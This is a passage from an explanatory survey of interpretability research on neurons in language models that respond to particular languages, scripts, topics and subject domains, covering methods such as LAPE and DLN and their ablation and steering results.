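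Such categories may arise because Pythia is trained to predict the next token, not to name parts of speech. "Was written" is often followed by "by" or "in", whereas "to write" usually needs an object, so a neuron that separates passives from other verbs would help with prediction. This could explain why the verb neuron skips passives, but not why it skips plural main verbs, since "the boys write" is just as likely as "to write" to be followed by an object.

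A linguist's category could still exist in the model as a combination of neurons. The layer 9 neuron and the passive neuron add their output to the same residual stream, so a later layer could respond to either one and cover more verbs than the layer 9 neuron does alone. To match the category, that layer would also have to filter out the passive neuron's response to "by" and get information about plural main verbs from another source.

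## Do some neurons detect the topic or kind of text?

A context neuron fires on most tokens of one kind of text, such as French or Go code, including tokens that are also common in other text. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find such neurons in the Pythia models for two reasons. The kind of text matters for so many predictions that a model may dedicate a whole neuron to it. It is also harder than a phrase to store in shared neurons, because a text can be of several kinds at once (a Go file can have French comments) and to different degrees.

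### French, Go and patents

They used three sets of labels with nine categories each: the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of files from GitHub, and the source of documents in Pythia's training dataset, the Pile. They averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and looked for single neurons that separated one category from the other eight. They started each parliamentary excerpt at a random point, since the opening might reveal which country was speaking. They also skipped the first 50 tokens of code files, which are often a licence notice.

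They then checked the activations token by token and found that some neurons fired almost only in one context. They show one such neuron for French, one for Go and one for documents from the US Patent Office.

They also compared each neuron's activations on the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the Go neuron, in layer 6 of Pythia-1B, fires on it only in Go code. This suggests that context neurons help determine what an ambiguous token means. Natural languages also have ambiguous tokens, such as "die", which is a verb in English and an article in German. A neuron that fires throughout German text would let later layers treat the two differently.

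To find out whether the model uses these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed them at zero, one at a time, and measured the change in loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token badly. In the 70M model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely changed it on other kinds of text. In the 6.9B model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, removing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A larger model may have more neurons that carry the same information, so losing one matters less. But the two figures may also differ in the kind of text measured, because the further examples from the 6.9B model are all neurons for a text's source, not for French.

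The ablations show that the neurons help with prediction, but not that they do so by resolving ambiguous tokens, because the losses are averaged over whole passages. A more direct test would check whether the loss rises most just after tokens like "return".

### Exceptions and hidden meanings

The labels aren't perfect. Many of the code neurons don't fire inside code comments, which are usually ordinary English. The French neuron also fires in text that isn't French when it reaches a French name or another token strongly associated with France, so its category is not quite "text in French". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge another limitation: all of the language samples were parliamentary proceedings, so the probes could have picked up on style or subject as well as language.

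Showing that a neuron has no second meaning is even harder, because a sample of text may not contain a rare second trigger, just as it may not contain whatever activates an apparently dead neuron. To find a second trigger for a neuron that detects French, researchers have to look for its strongest activations in text that is unlikely to contain French, and it's hard to know in advance which text to search.

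A second meaning might also do the model very little harm. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons that each represent one property of Python code and one property of romance novels. The two kinds of text hardly ever occur together, so later layers could use other information about the text to distinguish which property had activated a neuron. A French neuron could similarly have a second trigger that never appears in French text. The researchers therefore say that their context neurons seem to have one meaning, but don't claim to have proved it.

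### Topics and regions in GPT-2

In their later study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on medical text, such as PubMed abstracts, but not on other kinds of text. They show 30 more neurons that fire on particular parts of the Pile. Many of these neurons always fire on text that isn't in English, so a test that compared only French with English would not distinguish them from neurons that fire only on French.

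Three other neurons fire most strongly on tokens for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. They respond to particular words rather than to most of a passage, so they are not context neurons in the strict sense. They resemble the Pythia neuron that seemed to detect hockey but turned out to respond to Canada.

All of these neurons recur across separately trained copies of GPT-2. It is hard to say how common they are, because a program can check whether a token contains a digit but not whether a passage is about Japan. The researchers categorised neurons using the source of each document and a set of topics they had named by hand, and they believe this left many interpretable neurons uncategorised.

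### How a German neuron develops during training

EleutherAI released many checkpoints of its Pythia models, copies saved during training, which makes the models useful for studying how training works. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed one German neuron in the 70M model through these checkpoints. They tested every neuron in the model on 10,000 activations from German text and 10,000 from English.

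At some point in training, 229 neurons separated the two languages with an F1 of at least 0.85. Most did so only briefly, appearing around checkpoint 10 and dropping steeply in score by checkpoint 15. Removing them one at a time mostly had no noticeable effect on predictions in either language. Since English was the only other language in the test, some of these neurons may have detected non-English text in general.

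For part of training, the neuron that mattered most, in layer 3, was already a good German detector but had little effect on the model's predictions. Its F1 rose to 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. To measure its effect, Quirke and colleagues fixed it at its average activation on English text, which removes the information about German but keeps any constant contribution that later layers rely on. This raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by more than 10% by checkpoint 100.

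They then separated the neuron's direct and indirect effects on the output. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but held all later layers at their activations from a normal run. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the neuron but gave the later layers the activations they would have had without it. Both effects were large. The neuron directly makes common German tokens more likely and barely changes the probability of common English tokens. It also indirectly affects the output through neurons in later layers that respond to the beginning of a common German three-token phrase and predict how it continues. In the trained model, these later neurons do this only if the German neuron has fired.

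The model learned to predict the phrases around checkpoint 10, when most of its other abilities in both languages also appeared. Quirke and colleagues think this timing may be partly due to the learning rate, which rises at the start of Pythia's training. The phrase predictions did not noticeably depend on the German neuron until after about checkpoint 30. The dependence then grew gradually, and eventually removing the neuron more than doubled the loss on these phrases.

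It is unclear why this dependence forms, because the phrase predictions hardly improved as it grew. Quirke and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that it prevents false alarms. If phrases share neurons, other text can partly activate the neurons for a German phrase, and requiring the German neuron to be active as well would reduce these false alarms. They chose phrases for which the German neuron mattered a lot, so their results don't show how many German phrases depend on it.

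### How early attention supplies a summary of the text

Context neurons depend on attention to bring in information from the surrounding text. Gibson worked out how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, and used the result to find context-sensitive neurons mainly from the model's weights.

Six of the attention heads in this layer spread their attention widely over the preceding text and depend only weakly on what the tokens are. The weight that such a head gives to token $i$ is approximately

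$$\frac{p_i\,c(x_i)}{\sum_k p_k\,c(x_k)},$$

where $p_i$ depends on the token's position, $c(x_i)$ depends on which token it is, and the $p_i$ add up to one. The denominator is therefore a weighted average of $c$ over hundreds of tokens. Averages over so many tokens vary little within a text, and for these heads they are also fairly similar from one text to another. Gibson could therefore measure the denominators once, on a single "calibration text", and treat them as constants.

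With constant denominators, the calculation becomes much simpler. The six heads' combined effect on the input to neuron $j$ is roughly

$$\sum_i p_i\,s_j(x_i),$$

where $s_j(x_i)$ is a fixed score for each token in the vocabulary, which one can compute from the weights. The neuron in effect receives a weighted average of the scores of all the words so far. If 500 tokens have equal weight, a word with a score of 10 adds only 0.02, so it takes many such words to change the neuron's input much.

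Gibson kept neurons with large scores for at least 20 tokens, and found hundreds that seemed to respond to topics or styles. For one neuron, the highest-scoring tokens include "favour", "centre", "BBC" and "Scotland", and the lowest include "favor", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". It fires on text in Commonwealth English rather than American English. The neuron had not fired on the calibration text, so its label did not depend on that text containing British spellings. Other neurons had high scores for words related to astronomy, religion, music or role-playing games.

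Gibson checked the approximation against the real output of the six heads on 1,000 random web texts. The median correlation across the neurons was 0.95. The approximation works less well on text with an unusual share of very common words such as "the" and "of". On the Bible, for example, it consistently underestimated the input to a neuron for religious text. A calibration text from the same domain should reduce this kind of error.

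These results describe only part of each neuron's input. Gibson replaced the current token with "the" to isolate the effect of the surrounding text, but in normal use the current token also affects whether the neuron fires. A neuron with a clear list of high-scoring words may therefore fire on only some tokens in that kind of text. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the labels from each neuron's 50 highest-scoring tokens. Several neurons overlap, and at least four have labels related to programming. The method also applies only to the first layer. Extending it to models with rotary position embeddings would be difficult, because which of two tokens a head attends to more can change with their positions.

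### Subject domains

Researchers have also looked for neurons specific to a whole subject, such as medicine or mathematics. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, looked for them in two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. Both convert an image into vectors and pass these to a language model, Vicuna-7B, along with the question. The researchers measured how often each neuron fired in five domains, then computed the entropy of these frequencies, a score borrowed from research on language neurons. The entropy is low when a neuron fires mostly in one or two domains. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned each to the domains in which it fired often enough.

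| Domain | Language model neurons, LLaVA-NeXT | Language model neurons, InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 683 | 410 |
| Medicine | 915 | 774 |
| Driving | 1,536 | 1,567 |
| Documents | 423 | 556 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 2,120 | 1,419 |

The method always selects 1% of neurons, so the total number selected is not a finding. The LLaVA-NeXT column adds up to 5,677, which is more than 1% of the model's neurons, so some neurons must count for more than one domain.

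The differences between domains are more informative, but hard to interpret. Huo and colleagues suggest that a domain with more neurons is more demanding for the model. But each domain came from a single dataset, and the datasets differ in more than subject. The driving questions, for example, come with several images each, so a "driving" neuron might respond to the multiple images instead of the subject. Changing the activations of the selected neurons altered accuracy by at most 10%, so the researchers conclude that the models may not fully use domain-specific information.

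Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, take a different approach. They don't ask how often a neuron fires in a domain, but how consistently it contributes to what its layer adds to the residual stream there. For each token, they compute

$$e_j = a_j\,(w_{\text{out}}^{j}\cdot \hat d),$$

where $\hat d$ is the direction of the layer's whole output, scaled to length one. This is the neuron's share of the output. The shares of all the neurons in the layer add up to the output's length, and a neuron that works against the others has a negative share. A neuron's score is a cautious estimate of its average share across the domain: the average minus a penalty for uncertainty. To remove neurons that are useful everywhere, they also score the neurons on Wikipedia text and skip those that rank highly there.

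They tested the scores by setting the highest-scoring 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer to zero. In Qwen3-4B, they chose the neurons using programming problems from the benchmark MBPP+. Accuracy on these problems fell from 82% to 3%, and on another programming benchmark, HumanEval+, from 84% to 1%. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 fell less, from 94% to 85%, and general knowledge was unaffected.

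The table compares RACE with simpler scores on OLMo-3.1-32B, with neurons chosen using MATH-500. It shows accuracy in percent. AMC is a second set of mathematics problems, GPQA has difficult science questions, and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge.

| Neurons set to zero | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 79.9 | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| Top 1% by RACE | 56.8 | 14.2 | 39.8 | 82.7 |
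| Top 1% by average share | 74.0 | 25.4 | 41.4 | 80.8 |
| Top 1% by average size of activation | 63.9 | 21.6 | 40.4 | 81.3 |

RACE is the most selective, but even selecting neurons by average activation size turns up ones that matter much more for mathematics than for general knowledge. The penalty for uncertainty measures consistency less directly than the name suggests. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so with enough text a neuron with a few large contributions can score almost as high as one with many moderate ones.

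The domains also overlap. Removing Qwen's programming neurons raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 77% on programming problems and 24% on mathematics, but by only 3% on Wikipedia text. The last figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues had used Wikipedia text to filter out generally useful neurons.

It is also unclear whether the neurons represent a subject or something narrower. Without the filter, removing five neurons per layer reduced Qwen's accuracy on HumanEval+ from 84% to zero. Yet accuracy on MBPP+, which supplied the examples for choosing these neurons, fell only from 82% to 74%. A model that had lost the ability to program would fail both. The neurons may instead affect something specific to HumanEval+, such as the format of the answer.

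In another experiment, Wang and colleagues targeted a single Python feature, the comprehension, which is a compact way to build lists and similar objects. They scored neurons on 1,000 statements that contained a comprehension and removed ten neurons per layer. The number of MBPP+ solutions with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16. Of those 16, 14 were correct, but this doesn't measure how well the model did on the problems it now answered without comprehensions.

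## How are neurons for particular languages found?

A search for French neurons compares French with all other languages, and it must be repeated for each language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each neuron a single score, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which is low if the neuron fires mainly on one or two languages, whichever they are. Huo and colleagues later applied LAPE to subject domains.

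### The entropy score

The method has four steps:

1. Run 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through the model. For neuron $j$ and language $k$, record $p_j^k$, the share of tokens on which the neuron fires.
2. Divide each share by the neuron's total over all languages, so that the results add up to one.
3. Compute the entropy of these results.
4. Discard neurons that fire too rarely in every language. From the rest, take those with the lowest entropy until they make up 1% of the model's neurons.

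In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$q_j^k=\frac{p_j^k}{\sum_m p_j^m},\qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j=-\sum_k q_j^k\ln q_j^k.$$

Take a neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in one language and on 2% in each of three others. The rates add up to 0.66, so the normalised values are 0.909 and three times 0.030. The first contributes 0.087 to the entropy and the others 0.106 each, for a total of 0.40. The maximum for four languages is ln 4, or 1.39. Here are some other cases:

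| Firing rates in four languages | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.06, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.40 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 1.39 |

The second neuron fires a tenth as often as the first but has the same entropy, because step 2 removes the overall rate. The method therefore needs a minimum rate, which Tang and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model (0.515 for the 70B version of Meta's LLaMA-2). A neuron belongs to every language in which it exceeds this rate, so it can belong to more than one.

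LLaMA-2 is a gated model, and "fires" here means that the gate is above zero. The linear input plays no part in the score.

### Language neurons in LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues used seven languages. In the 70B model, the lowest 1% is about 23,000 neurons. Six languages have between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish), but English has only 836. These numbers add up to about 34,500, so each neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of theirs.

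The low number for English is odd, since English makes up about 90% of LLaMA-2's training data. Tang and colleagues speculate that the model needs fewer dedicated neurons for its dominant language. Later work suggests that LAPE misses most of the neurons that distinguish English from other languages.

Most of the language neurons are near the two ends of the network. The second of the 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues also gave the model the same questions in several languages and compared its internal vectors for them. The vectors quickly became more similar in the early layers and less similar again towards the end, so similarity was generally high where language neurons were few. They infer that the early neurons help translate each language into a shared representation and that the late ones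 help turn it back into words. The similarity pattern supports this, but they did not test it by ablating the early and late neurons separately.

Setting each language's neurons to zero as a group raised perplexity mainly on that language, with little effect on most others. The effects were less specific when neurons were selected by average activation instead of firing rate. For example, removing the "Indonesian" neurons also worsened performance on Spanish.

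They then had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions in each language, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for four of the languages:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
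| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Each language's grade falls most when its own neurons are removed, while removing random neurons hardly changes it. But the separation between languages is much weaker than the perplexity results suggest. Removing the Spanish neurons lowers the French grade almost as much as removing the French ones. Removing any language's neurons also lowers the grades for all the other languages in the table, though sometimes only slightly.

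Raising the activations of these neurons can also make the model more likely to answer in a particular language. LLaMA-2 sometimes answers a question in the wrong language, usually English. When Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for the question's language to their average activation for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 87% to 99% for Chinese. The answers' grades mostly improved slightly too.

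### Scoring how well a neuron separates languages

LAPE depends on how often a neuron fires, but not on how strongly. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a score that takes strength into account. The researchers collected 500 short texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's activations over each text. For each language, they scored how well these values pick out that language's texts from all 3,000, using average precision. A neuron with no information about the language would score about 0.17, because one text in six is in that language.

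They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. A neuron with a very low score also separates the language from the rest, but it activates less on that language than on the others. LAPE has no equivalent of this second group.

Both the high-scoring and the low-scoring neurons affect which language the model writes in. Kojima and colleagues fixed the selected neurons at their median value for a language and let the model generate text without a prompt. In BLOOM-1.7B, a multilingual model, the share of texts in the intended language averaged 12% before the intervention. It rose to 55% with only the high-scoring neurons fixed, 60% with only the low-scoring ones, and 93% with both. For Chinese, the share was 1% with only the high-scoring neurons fixed and 89% with only the low-scoring ones. The method worked less well on LLaMA-2 7B, where the average was only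 36% with both groups fixed.

An explicit instruction to use one language usually overrides the neurons for another. When a prompt asked LLaMA-2 7B to translate into "a target language" without naming one, fixing the activations of the German neurons raised the share of German output from 0% to 66%. When the prompt named Japanese, the German neurons made almost no difference. Only the Chinese neurons overrode the instruction, making 96% of the requested Japanese translations come out in Chinese.

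Kojima and colleagues report that any two languages share less than 5% of their language-specific neurons. This is true of XGLM-564M, their main example, but in the smallest BLOOM model French and Spanish share 168 of 2,000 neurons, or 8%. Like Tang and colleagues, they found the language neurons mostly in the first and last few layers.

The two studies count different things as neurons, though. Kojima and colleagues list 1,359,872 neurons for LLaMA-2 7B, against about 352,000 in the study by Tang and colleagues. Counting every output of the matrices in both the attention and the feed-forward layers gives the larger number, so most of these "neurons" are not feed-forward neurons.

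### More languages and newer models

*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The language neurons in Llama-3.1 were mostly in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

Related languages shared many neurons. Swedish and Danish, for example, had a little over 400 each and shared 290 of them. Languages written in non-Latin scripts tended to have more neurons and to share few of them with Latin-script languages. Tibetan had 1,492 and Hindi 781, compared with 284 for German. English again had the fewest, with 61.

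Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the early peak disappeared because of differences in architecture or training data. They also compared 21 languages rather than seven, which could matter because a neuron's entropy depends on which languages are compared. But the choice of languages can't explain most of the difference, so something about the models must. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) includes a LAPE analysis of Llama-3.1-8B with Wikipedia text in the original seven languages, and 3,161 of the 4,587 neurons were again in layers 17 to 28. The first layer had only 43, while the first layer of LLaMA-2 7B had 274 for Vietnamese alone.

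Tang and colleagues' own counts for BLOOM-7B also show no early peak. The first nine of its 30 layers have almost no language neurons, while the last has 763 for Indonesian alone. BLOOM's training data was far more multilingual than LLaMA-2's, so exposure to many languages might be the reason. The tokenizer might also matter. Llama 3.1's vocabulary is four times as large as LLaMA-2's, so it should split fewer foreign words into fragments that the early layers have to combine. None of these studies tested either explanation.

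The method also affects the results somewhat. Kojima and colleagues did find an early peak for most languages in BLOOM, though they studied smaller versions of the model. The early peak may be due to their broader definition of a neuron or their use of activation strength.

Gurgurov and colleagues also tested whether the neurons could control the language of an answer. They asked Llama-3.1 six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in each language and tried to make it answer in another. They set the neurons for the question's language to zero and added the target language's average activations to the existing values of the target language's neurons. This succeeded 55% of the time when they selected 5% of the model's neurons instead of 1%. Replacing the values instead of adding to them worked less often, 43% of the time, perhaps because it erases whatever else the neurons were contributing.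 Languages that are probably rare in the training data were the hardest to produce.

### Programming languages

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same score to 11 programming languages and English. They used two models, Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B (LLaMA-2 with extra training on code), and up to 50,000 files or articles per language. To make the languages easier to compare, they selected the same number of neurons for each, about 400 in the main test.

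Most of these neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Llama 3.1 has few neurons for human languages in its early layers, so where language neurons appear depends on the texts as well as the model. Neurons specific to one programming language were mainly in layers 29 to 31, where the model selects the exact next token.

In Llama 3.1, setting a language's neurons to zero usually raised perplexity more on that language than on others, and the gap grew as the researchers zeroed more neurons. The gap was much smaller for C# and Java. The internal representations of these two languages best match those of other programming languages, so they may have few neurons specific to them. In CodeLlama, only zeroing the English neurons had an effect clearly specific to the language. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that the programming languages share most of their neurons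 because the model was trained heavily on code.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) also reports neurons for individual programming languages and a set that supports code generation in general. It places language-specific syntax mainly in the lower layers and meaning the languages share in the middle layers.

### When the values differ but the sign does not

Suppose a neuron's gate is always between 2 and 4 on French text and between 0 and 1 on text in any other language. The gate's value is enough to identify French, but it is above zero on every token in every language, so LAPE gives the neuron the highest possible entropy. If all the values were negative instead, the neuron would never fire and step 4 would discard it, however much the values differed between languages.

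*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, makes this criticism and proposes an alternative called DLN. The criticism hardly applies to the score used by Kojima and colleagues, which ranks texts by average activation and would find both kinds of neuron. DLN compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the probability densities of the neuron's activation in languages $A$ and $B$, the overlap between the two languages is

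$$O(A,B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\min\{f_A(a),\,f_B(a)\}\,\mathrm{d}a.$$

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For example, if one language's activations are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and another's from 1 to 3, both densities have a height of 0.5 and both cover the range from 1 to 2, so the overlap is 0.5. The neuron in the French example has an overlap of 0 between French and every other language.

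DLN then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. It labels the neuron with the smaller group, which may contain one language or several. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron qualified if this largest overlap was at most 0.40. This gave 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups of languages. Only 989 of the single-language neurons were also among the 4,587 that LAPE selected.

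To test the neurons, the researchers replaced each one's activation with its average over the other languages and measured how much the loss rose. Per neuron, the loss on the target language rose 4.9 times as much as with LAPE on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES, a set of professionally translated sentences. The loss on other languages barely rose. Shifting random neurons by an equivalent amount raised the loss by only 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the DLN neurons, so the size of the change does not explain the effect.

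Part of DLN's advantage depends on the kind of intervention. The researchers also tried setting the neurons to zero, which is how Tang and colleagues tested LAPE. The same calculation then gives a factor of about 2.4, so DLN still does better, but by half as much.

### English neurons that are quiet on English

The type of intervention matters most for English. LAPE found 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and changing them had almost no effect. DLN found 188 English neurons. Setting these to zero raised the loss on English by 0.011, but setting them to their average value on the other languages raised it by 1.466.

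The activations explain this contrast. The DLN neurons' average activation is already close to zero on English text, at 0.05, but is 0.69 on the other languages. Most of these English neurons are better described as neurons for text that isn't English, like some of those in GPT-2. DLN labels them "English" because English is the smaller of the two groups. LAPE misses them because they fire on too many languages. A neuron that fires equally often on six languages and never on the seventh has an entropy of 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95.

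Setting the neurons to zero does little harm to English, so the model doesn't seem to need them to process it. The damage to English comes from switching on a signal that normally accompanies other languages.

A steering test supports this reading. The researchers divided the English neurons by whether their average activation on English was positive or negative. They tried to switch the model's output from English to another language by setting the English neurons to their average values on other languages and the target language's neurons to their usual values on that language. With the negative group, 75% of outputs were in the intended language, compared with 15% for the positive group and 1% for LAPE's neurons. Switches into English succeeded more than 95% of the time with both the positive group and LAPE's neurons, compared with 71% for the negative group.

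The distributions also make it easier to measure a gated neuron by the product of the gate and the linear input. In Llama-3.1, this product is positive on about half of all tokens in every layer, so counting positive values reveals little about the language. Selecting neurons by the product instead of the gate reduced the ratio of damage on the target language to damage on other languages from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, but only from 273.7 to 193.9 for DLN.

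### The shared Chinese and Japanese neurons

DLN found only 27 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for Chinese alone, and changing them had almost no effect. Chinese was the only language on which DLN did worse than LAPE. But DLN also assigned 376 neurons to groups that include Chinese, and 232 of these are for Chinese and Japanese only. Changing those 232 raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The same pair formed the largest group in Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

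This fits the overlap Tang and colleagues found in LLaMA-2, and both studies point to the characters the two languages share. If shared characters do explain the overlap, some of these neurons may respond to a writing system rather than a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses LAPE to examine this distinction.

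## Do language neurons respond to the language or to its script, and what do they contribute?

People usually write Hindi in the Devanagari script but also in Latin letters, so the script can change while the language stays the same. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used such changes to test whether language neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B respond to the language or to its script.

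### The same sentences in Latin letters

One experiment used the same set of sentences in Hindi, Russian, Chinese, Urdu and other languages, converted to Latin letters with an automatic tool. The conversion keeps the words and their order but replaces the characters, and therefore nearly all the tokens. The researchers selected language neurons with LAPE, the entropy score, once on the original text and once on the converted text. In a second experiment, they shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script and most of the tokens.

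They compared two sets of neurons using Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. The last column of the table shows what the typical results would mean for two sets of 100 neurons.

| Change to the text | Jaccard similarity | Shared neurons out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.11 | 20 |
| Latin letters, Llama-3-8B | 0.25 | 40 |
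| Shuffled words | 0.60 | 75 |

The similarity after shuffling was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and the languages written in Cyrillic. So most language neurons don't depend on word order, but many depend on how the words are written. The neurons for text converted to Latin letters had almost nothing in common with the English ones either, so Latin letters alone don't make a model process Hindi as English.

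Verma and colleagues describe the sets for the two scripts as almost disjoint. This slightly overstates the separation, because two random sets, each with 1% of a model's neurons, would have a similarity of only 0.005.

### How much could tokenisation explain?

Converting the script changes nearly every token and shuffling changes very few, so neurons that respond to particular tokens would produce the same results as neurons that respond to a script. Verma and colleagues argue that tokenisation is not the whole explanation because the similarity stays low in the middle of the network, peaking there at about 0.3 in Llama-3.2-1B. But the effect of different tokens could persist into those layers, especially if the model doesn't understand the converted text.

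They tested how well the models understood both versions by having them translate each into English. Higher scores in the table mean the translation was closer in meaning to a reference translation.

| Language | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, Latin | Gemma-2-9B, original | Gemma-2-9B, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
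| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

They conclude that a lack of training on converted text can't explain the separate neurons. This is convincing for Russian but not for Japanese or Chinese. Converted Chinese is also harder for anyone to understand, because many characters share a pronunciation.

The method for selecting neurons may also exaggerate the difference. LAPE compares languages with one another, so converting the other languages' scripts can change a neuron's entropy even if it responds to Hindi as before. Some English neurons qualified only in the run with the original scripts, although the English text was the same in both runs. Measuring how often the original Hindi neurons fire on converted Hindi would avoid this problem.

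Serbian is a better test in one respect, because its speakers regularly use both Latin and Cyrillic. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used sparse autoencoders on five Gemma 3 models to record which features were active on the last token of 30 Serbian sentences, each written in both scripts. The two scripts share no tokens in the models' vocabulary. The sets of active features for the same sentence in both scripts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The similarity for the same sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

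The two results are compatible. Karne counted all active features, many of which probably represent meaning, whereas LAPE selects the few neurons that distinguish one language from another. A model could represent a sentence's meaning similarly in both scripts and still have separate neurons that mark the script. The models were probably also trained on far more Serbian in both scripts than Japanese in Latin letters.

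### Which neurons matter when the model writes

Some neurons qualified as language neurons for the same language in both scripts. Verma and colleagues found that the average activations of these neurons predicted a language's family, syntax and sounds better than those of neurons tied to one script. Language family was predictable from early layers, but sounds mainly from the deepest ones. This is fairly weak evidence of abstract knowledge, because each language supplies only one data point and the score uses the best-predicted property in each category.

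They also replaced the neurons' activations on Hindi text, using the average activations on English for neurons from the script experiment and zero for those from the shuffling experiment. The table shows the resulting perplexity on Hindi divided by the normal perplexity, so 1 means no change.

| Hindi neurons | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Selected only in Devanagari | 0.31 | 7.74 |
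| Selected with and without shuffling | 2.79 | 4.35 |
| Selected only with normal word order | 1.08 | 0.86 |

The 0.31 is not an improvement. The smaller model often abandoned Hindi and continued in English, which is easier for it to predict.

Neurons tied to the Devanagari script affected generation much more than script-independent neurons did. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which concludes that generation depends most on neurons that are unaffected by changes in surface form. The word-order results do support that conclusion. However, removing the neurons that were unaffected by shuffling word order also caused script errors, with the models mixing Latin letters into Hindi words.

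The effects were clearer in some cases than in others. In Llama-3-8B, removing the English or French neurons that survived shuffling did no clear damage. In Gemma-2-2B, removing even random sets of neurons changed perplexity by factors between 0.15 and 3.15, so the results for the selected neurons are hard to interpret.

### Choosing a language and being good at it

A neuron could make a model write in French without improving its French. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence for this distinction in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*. They used LAPE to find neurons for 18 languages in six models, then raised each neuron's activation to a high value taken from its activations on that language.

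They report an average success rate of over 90% at steering models towards another language. But they counted an intervention as a success if it made the answer in the new language even slightly more likely relative to the answer in the original one, whether or not the model switched languages.

Their translation test is more informative. They asked models to translate from English with two kinds of prompt, one that named the language and one that asked only for "the target language". The table shows SeaLLMs-v3 7B's BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they raised the neurons' activations.

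| Translation into | Named, before | Named, after | Not named, before | Not named, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.5 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Indonesian | 30.0 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| Estonian | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Haitian Creole | 5.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

When the prompt didn't name the language, raising the neurons' activations largely made up for the missing instruction. When the prompt did name it, raising them helped little or did harm. The model's Estonian was poor with either prompt, and raising the activations didn't improve it. Gemma 2 9B was harder to control, and its French score without a named language rose only from 0.6 to 4.5.

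On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, raising the activations of neurons for the test's own language changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Raising the activations of another language's neurons usually reduced accuracy, by up to 7.2 points.

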